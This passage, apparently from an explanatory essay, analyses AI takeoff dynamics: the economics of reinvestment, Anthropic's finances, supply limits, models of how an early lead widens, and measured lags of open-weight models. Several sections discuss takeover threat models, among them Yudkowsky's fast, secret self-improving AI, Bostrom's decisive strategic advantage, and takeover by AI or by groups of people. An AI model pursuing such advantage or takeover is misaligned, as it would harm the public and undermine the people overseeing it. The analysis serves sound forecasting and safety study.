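Kording and Marinescu cite evidence for saturation: people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and additional researchers contribute less to science than earlier ones did. This evidence comes only from people, so it is a weak guide to AI systems far outside the human range. The argument also depends on physical capacity growing slowly. AI could design better robots and factories, although someone would still have to build them.

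A fivefold limit on world output would also leave AI companies much room to grow. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, while the United States spends about $1 trillion a year on private research alone. For now, *a* probably depends more on what customers want and what rivals charge than on the saturation of intelligence.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that the reinvestment loop will matter more than automated research. It estimates that research and development has accounted for only about 20% of American labour productivity growth since 1988, and capital investment for about half. American employers spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on research. Automating ordinary jobs would therefore produce more value than automating research, and the larger economy could reinvest that value in more chips,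 machines and AI workers, which Epoch AI calls a "general automation explosion".

It also predicts that most other jobs will be automated before research, because research takes more than reasoning. It estimates that a system with only abstract reasoning skills could do six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. The other eight include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

The prediction about order is less convincing than the comparison of values, because AI research doesn't involve lab work such as preparing tissue samples, and AI companies are quickly automating their own work. The 20% is also an average over all research, so we can infer little from it about research that makes AI workers cheaper or better. Such research would raise the value of automating ordinary jobs too. Developers seem to expect large returns from it, since most of Anthropic's compute spending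 in 2025 went to research and development.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than under its long-term ones.

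Anthropic's operating loss of 3% of revenue is consistent with a working loop, because its expenses include research and training. A company that spent everything it earned on running and improving its models would roughly break even. Nolan adds that the expenses include $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding these charges and share-based pay, Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19%.

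The accounts also allow two very rough estimates of *a*. Over the past year, revenue grew about 12-fold while spending on compute grew about fourfold by Epoch AI's estimate, which gives an exponent of 1.8. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose 47% and adjusted costs rose about 54%, which gives 0.9.

Neither figure isolates the effect of compute. In the annual estimate, all the gains from better software and from customers just discovering coding agents count as returns to compute. The quarterly estimate uses total costs, including temporarily expensive compute and research that may pay off later. But if the lower figure persisted, Anthropic would need outside money to keep growing at the same pace.

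Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated payments for compute.

The payments stretch over many years. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion falls due in the next 12 months. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, these payments would leave none of it for salaries or other costs. If it grew by 20% a quarter, revenue would total about $110 billion over the same period and comfortably cover them. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would cover about two years of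 payments at $70 billion a year, but only a sixth of the total due over all years.

Investors supplied much of that money. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a funding round in the spring, about twice its revenue for the first nine months of the year. So customer revenue roughly covers Anthropic's current costs, but its planned expansion depends on investors, lenders and future revenue.

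In the reinvestment model, outside capital adds to d*K*/d*t* and makes compute grow faster without changing *a*, so rapid growth in compute is not evidence that the loop sustains itself. Investors provide this capital because they expect growth. If revenue fell short of their expectations, Anthropic could lose both revenue and outside capital at once.

### Borrowing, power and chip packaging

Some of the outside capital comes from companies that sell compute to the developer. *Meet the father of Claude* (2026), a profile by the investment firm InterCapital, describes an April 2026 deal in which Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic. In return, Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon gains a large customer, but if Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon could lose money on its stake and lose cloud sales at the same time.

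Borrowing adds to the risk. Debt lets cloud companies build data centres before customers have paid for the AI labour, but the companies have to repay it even if those customers never come. When companies also finance one another, financial trouble at one is more likely to spread to the others.

Supply also limits growth in compute, which is the smaller of what the developer can pay for and what suppliers can build and connect. A data centre needs chips, power equipment and a grid connection, and AI chips need memory and packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit). A shortage of any one of these can leave the others idle, however much money the developer has.

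In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity use would little more than double, from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030. The world's stock of AI compute has been doubling every seven months since 2022, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by almost 400. AI's share of data centres' electricity use would rise, and newer chips do more work per unit of electricity. But the gap between the two growth rates is very large, so either electricity supply will grow much faster than the agency projected or the growth of compute will slow.

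## Whether an early lead grows into a large gap

Shortages of chips and electricity affect every developer, but one that is a few months ahead gets better AI researchers first and can sell the better product first. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival slightly behind it, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The size of the gap depends on how fast all developers are improving and how much of the leader's progress reaches its rivals.

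### The same lag can mean a larger gap

Suppose two developers follow the same path, but one is three months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always 2^(3/6), or about 1.41, times as capable as the follower.

Now suppose that growth is hyperbolic, with capability proportional to 1/(*t*\* − *t*)². Here *t*\* is the date at which the curve would reach infinity. (The general growth equation gives this curve when *m* is 1.5.) When the leader is *x* months from that date, the follower is *x* + 3 months from it, so:

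leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = ((*x* + 3) ÷ *x*)²

| Months until *t*\* | Ratio if capability doubles every six months | Ratio if growth is hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 16 |

The follower is three months behind in every row. The ratio is the factor by which the leader has improved in the last three months, so it rises when percentage growth speeds up and falls when it slows. With *m* at 0.5, for example, capability grows as the square of the time since the start, and the leader is 1.78 times ahead after one year but only 1.11 times ahead after five.

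A one-off jump in speed is enough to open a large gap. At Forethought's central values, full automation shortens the doubling time of software efficiency from three months to about 11 days. A developer that automated its research three months before its rival would double its software efficiency eight times in that period, making its software 256 times as efficient. The rival would then get the same speed-up, but the ratio would stay at 256 until the leader's growth slowed. If the leader came close to some limit on what software can do, the rival would catch up. If each round of improvement had a minimum length, the ratio would still rise unless the gain per round stopped rising.

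The size of a gap also depends on the scale. The ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but Ord notes that rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same progress is exponential. The lag in months is the same on both scales, which makes it easier to compare across tests.

### What lengthens or shortens the lag

A leader with more revenue can buy more compute and pull further ahead. It can also use a new model for its own research before anyone else has access to it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models, whose weights stay private, have a further advantage because they may be able to train directly on feedback from their users. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see how people use them.

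Other forces help the follower. It can learn from published papers and from researchers who change employers, and it can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Catching up is also cheaper than leading. By Epoch AI's figures, algorithms and chips together improve about fourfold a year, so a developer that trains an equally good model six months later needs to spend only about half as much, provided it has learned the better methods.

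The follower's model may also be cheaper to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares the open-weight GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier that performs similarly on short tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at list prices and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

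In a 2008 exchange published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson listed what makes the best competitor much better than the second best, and Yudkowsky agreed with every item. The gap tends to be larger when competitors have unequal resources, when past wins help a competitor win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to be smaller when information leaks, or when competitors share standards, need each other's products or own shares in each other. Amazon is an example of the last two, since it has its own model but also sells compute to Anthropic and owns part of the company.

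### Adding spillovers

A simple model can combine these forces. Let *G* be the gap in capability, measured in doublings, and let *s* be the rate at which leaked ideas close it. Then

d*G*/d*t* = leader's own growth rate − follower's own growth rate − *s* × *G*

Suppose that a rich leader would double its capability every six months on its own, and a poorer follower every nine. Without leaks, the gap widens forever, and the leader's advantage grows fourfold in three years. If leaks alone would halve the gap every year, the gap settles at 0.96 doublings, which puts the leader 1.9 times ahead and the follower about six months behind. If leaks would halve the gap every six months, the follower is only three months behind. A follower can therefore stay a fixed time behind a leader that has far more resources.

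Now give both developers the same resources, but let each one's growth rate depend on its own capability, as in the research loop. Write *g* for their growth rate when they are level. While the gap is small, the leader grows faster by about (*m* − 1) × *g* × *G*, so:

d*G*/d*t* ≈ ((*m* − 1) × *g* − *s*) × *G*

The gap shrinks only if *s* is larger than (*m* − 1) × *g*. This means that leaks alone would have to halve the gap in less time than the doubling time divided by *m* − 1.

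| Doubling time of capability | Leaks must halve the gap within, if *m* = 1.1 | If *m* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 10 months | 2 months |

When *m* is only just above 1, even slow leaks keep the developers' capabilities close. When it is 1.5, leaks that are fast enough today may be far too slow once capability doubles every month. If research becomes ten times as fast, people will not change jobs and take ideas with them ten times as often. But a follower's AI agents might copy the method in a new paper within hours. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

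### One project against the rest of the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether a single project could outgrow everyone else combined. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, as industry did, with many people building on one another's inventions. Yudkowsky expected the change to be extremely fast. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

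Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s to make itself more productive. The team understood the coming technology better than almost anyone, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

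Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He added that people make the easiest improvements first. He also said that a model of explosive growth is easy to write down, and that start-ups often forecast explosive sales this way but few achieve them. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier changes, such as the origin of life, because information had come to leak much more easily.

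Yudkowsky thought each improvement to an AI would feed into the next more directly than improvements to Engelbart's tools did. He also argued that the improvements would stay within the AI that made them. AI programs of the time shared data but hardly ever shared what they had learned. Even two systems with the same source code would need a special language to exchange new concepts, and exchange between systems with different designs would be harder still. An AI could therefore change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to another AI. He attributed many of the diminishing returns in human economies to bad incentives, large organisations and regulation, which he didn't expect to limit a single mind.

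Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the AI's rapid self-improvement took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

Today's AI weakens Yudkowsky's argument that improvements stay local. Most leading models have related designs and can communicate in ordinary text, and one model's answers can train another. Anyone can download an open-weight model, which contains the kind of ready-made learning he said programmers could not buy.

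But Hanson's argument from Engelbart is weaker now too. A developer with enough compute could run its own large community of AI copies that build and use tools. Whether the copies would supply the thousands of small insights depends on the returns to parallel labour. If they mostly have the same ideas, a company with a million of them may still learn a lot from outsiders.

### Decisive strategic advantage

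In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the most extreme result of a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that a project's technology and other strengths would let it achieve complete world domination. This doesn't require outproducing the rest of the world, since a small project with a decisive weapon might have such an advantage. A company with half the world's income might still lack one, because a government could arrest its directors.

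Bostrom thought one project was more likely to get such an advantage if the transition to superintelligence was very fast, because rivals would have no time to catch up. Suppose, for illustration, that domination takes a hundredfold advantage in capability and the nearest rival is three months behind. Under exponential growth, capability would have to double about every two weeks to give the leader that advantage. On the hyperbolic curve, the leader would reach it only ten days before *t*\*. The leader would then need time to act, and plans that involve factories or armies take longer than ten days.

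An owner may also decline to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to take over the world.

| Outcome | What has to be true of returns | What has to be true of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Growth spreads across many firms (Hanson) | Progress comes from many small insights, and no project's own loop is much stronger than everyone else's | Ideas and tools spread quickly compared with growth |
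| One project outgrows the world (Yudkowsky) | One system gets strong returns from improving itself, over a very large range | Other systems can make little use of its improvements |
| One project gains a decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom) | The leader improves enough within the lag to overpower its rivals, with or without an asymptote | Nobody copies or stops the project before it acts |

### How large the gaps are

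The best data compare open-weight models with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. Two other estimates cover only cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses scores from existing tests, while AISI runs its own. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are secret.

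| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
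| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The general lag shows little sign of having grown. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. The last figure had risen to 93 days by December because no better open-weight model had come out. Epoch AI previously estimated the average lag at three months and now estimates it at four. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025.

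Steady lags fit Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's, but they are a weak test of what happens if growth accelerates strongly. Under ordinary exponential growth, two developers with equal resources would stay the same distance apart even without spillovers. The period after October 2025 is a better test, because METR estimates that Anthropic then began improving its models about twice as fast. If open-weight models have stayed about as many months behind since then, their developers must have sped up too, but the gap in capability has still grown. When the growth rate doubles, a three-month lag goes from a factor of 1.41 in capability to a factor of 2.

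Leads among the top laboratories are smaller, and the leader changes often. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index in October, with 169 points each. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 157 in early September, but Google designs its Flash models mainly for speed and low cost. Epoch AI's average open-weight gap of 8 points corresponds to four months, so at that rate Google was about six weeks behind in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

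The order also depends on the test. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the Chinese model at 55 on its index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 (58) but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (both 53). So far, no laboratory that has taken first place in public scores has both kept and widened its lead.

### How much followers owe to distillation

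If followers depend heavily on distillation, leaders could lengthen the lag by guarding their models' outputs. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes a dispute over how much Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and three American security agencies have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, says its earlier model K3 improved mainly through original changes to the architecture. 佘 adds that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro after Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences, and treats this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese progress comes entirely from distillation.

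The example counts against the strongest version of the claim. But Moonshot has an obvious interest in denying distillation, and a company can both use a new architecture and distil. Moonshot might also have collected the outputs before the defences improved, or found a way around them. The lag over the next several releases would be better evidence, but there has been only one so far. That release, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind the frontier, compared with 95 for K3.

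Distillation also depends on whether the leader releases its best model, because rivals need the model's answers to copy it. A leader that keeps the model for internal research prevents this, although staff can still leave and take ideas with them. It also gives up the revenue the model would have earned. A developer that needs customers' money to buy chips therefore has to let rivals see some of what its models can do, while one with patient investors could keep its best model private for longer.

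### Gaps that outsiders cannot see

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a score reflects what both developers can really do, then:

internal lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Suppose the public lag is three months, the leader keeps its model for three months before releasing it, and the follower keeps its own for one month. The internal lag is then five months. On the hyperbolic curve, a five-month lag would put the leader 2 times ahead a year before *t*\* and 7 times ahead three months before it, compared with 1.56 and 4 times for a three-month lag.

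The difference can also be reversed if the follower waits longer. The lag also depends on what counts as a release. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, so its lag was 52 days if measured to the start of sales and 64 if measured to the publication of the weights.

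Leading developers seem to hold back important models. OpenAI and Anthropic obtained some of their best mathematical results with unreleased models. Developers use their internal models for research, so the gap between those models is the one that affects the research loop. If rapid progress made a leader more cautious about releasing models, the public gap could stay the same while the internal one grew.

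Public scores can also hide part of the gap because followers seem to do relatively better on tests they can prepare for. The LessWrong post reports a longer lag on private benchmarks. AISI found a similar difference between short and long tasks, with GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow cybersecurity problems but almost seven behind on a simulated attack on a company network. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. If the pattern holds more widely, followers are further behind on the long tasks that matter most for automating research.

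### Labour, revenue and power

A developer with a better benchmark score doesn't necessarily have more total AI labour. The number of AI copies it can run depends on compute as well as software, so a developer with 1.41 times its rival's software efficiency but a third of its rival's compute can run less than half as many copies.

Compute is much less evenly divided than benchmark scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. If software efficiency doubles every six months, Chinese developers would need a software lead of about 17 months to run as many copies as American developers. This comparison is rough because it covers countries, and companies can rent chips abroad. It also treats all copies as equally capable, but extra copies of a weaker model don't help with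 problems that model can never solve. On a single large job with a returns exponent of 0.6, seven times as many copies would do only about three times as much work.

A lead in compute can fade quickly too. The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If growth had always been this fast and nobody had retired any chips, 60% of the total would be less than a year old. At that rate, if a developer with 30% of the world's compute stopped buying, it would have 12% a year later. To keep its lead, it would need continuing revenue or money from investors.

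Revenue depends on which tasks customers will pay the leader to do. According to Interconnects, many people still pay for the most intelligent model, but the cost of a task falls sharply once an open-weight model can do it. Closed models have stayed ahead by taking on new, more valuable tasks. If new capabilities stopped being worth much more to customers than the old ones, a leader's income could shrink even while its lead in months stayed the same.

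Power is even harder to infer from a model's score. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive labour. If this continues, whoever controls the most compute could control much of the world's skilled labour, even with a model slightly worse than the best. They consider takeover by a group of people a risk alongside takeover by AI. To make this less likely, they recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI open to many parties. Wide access would also increase spillovers, including to developers that take fewer precautions.
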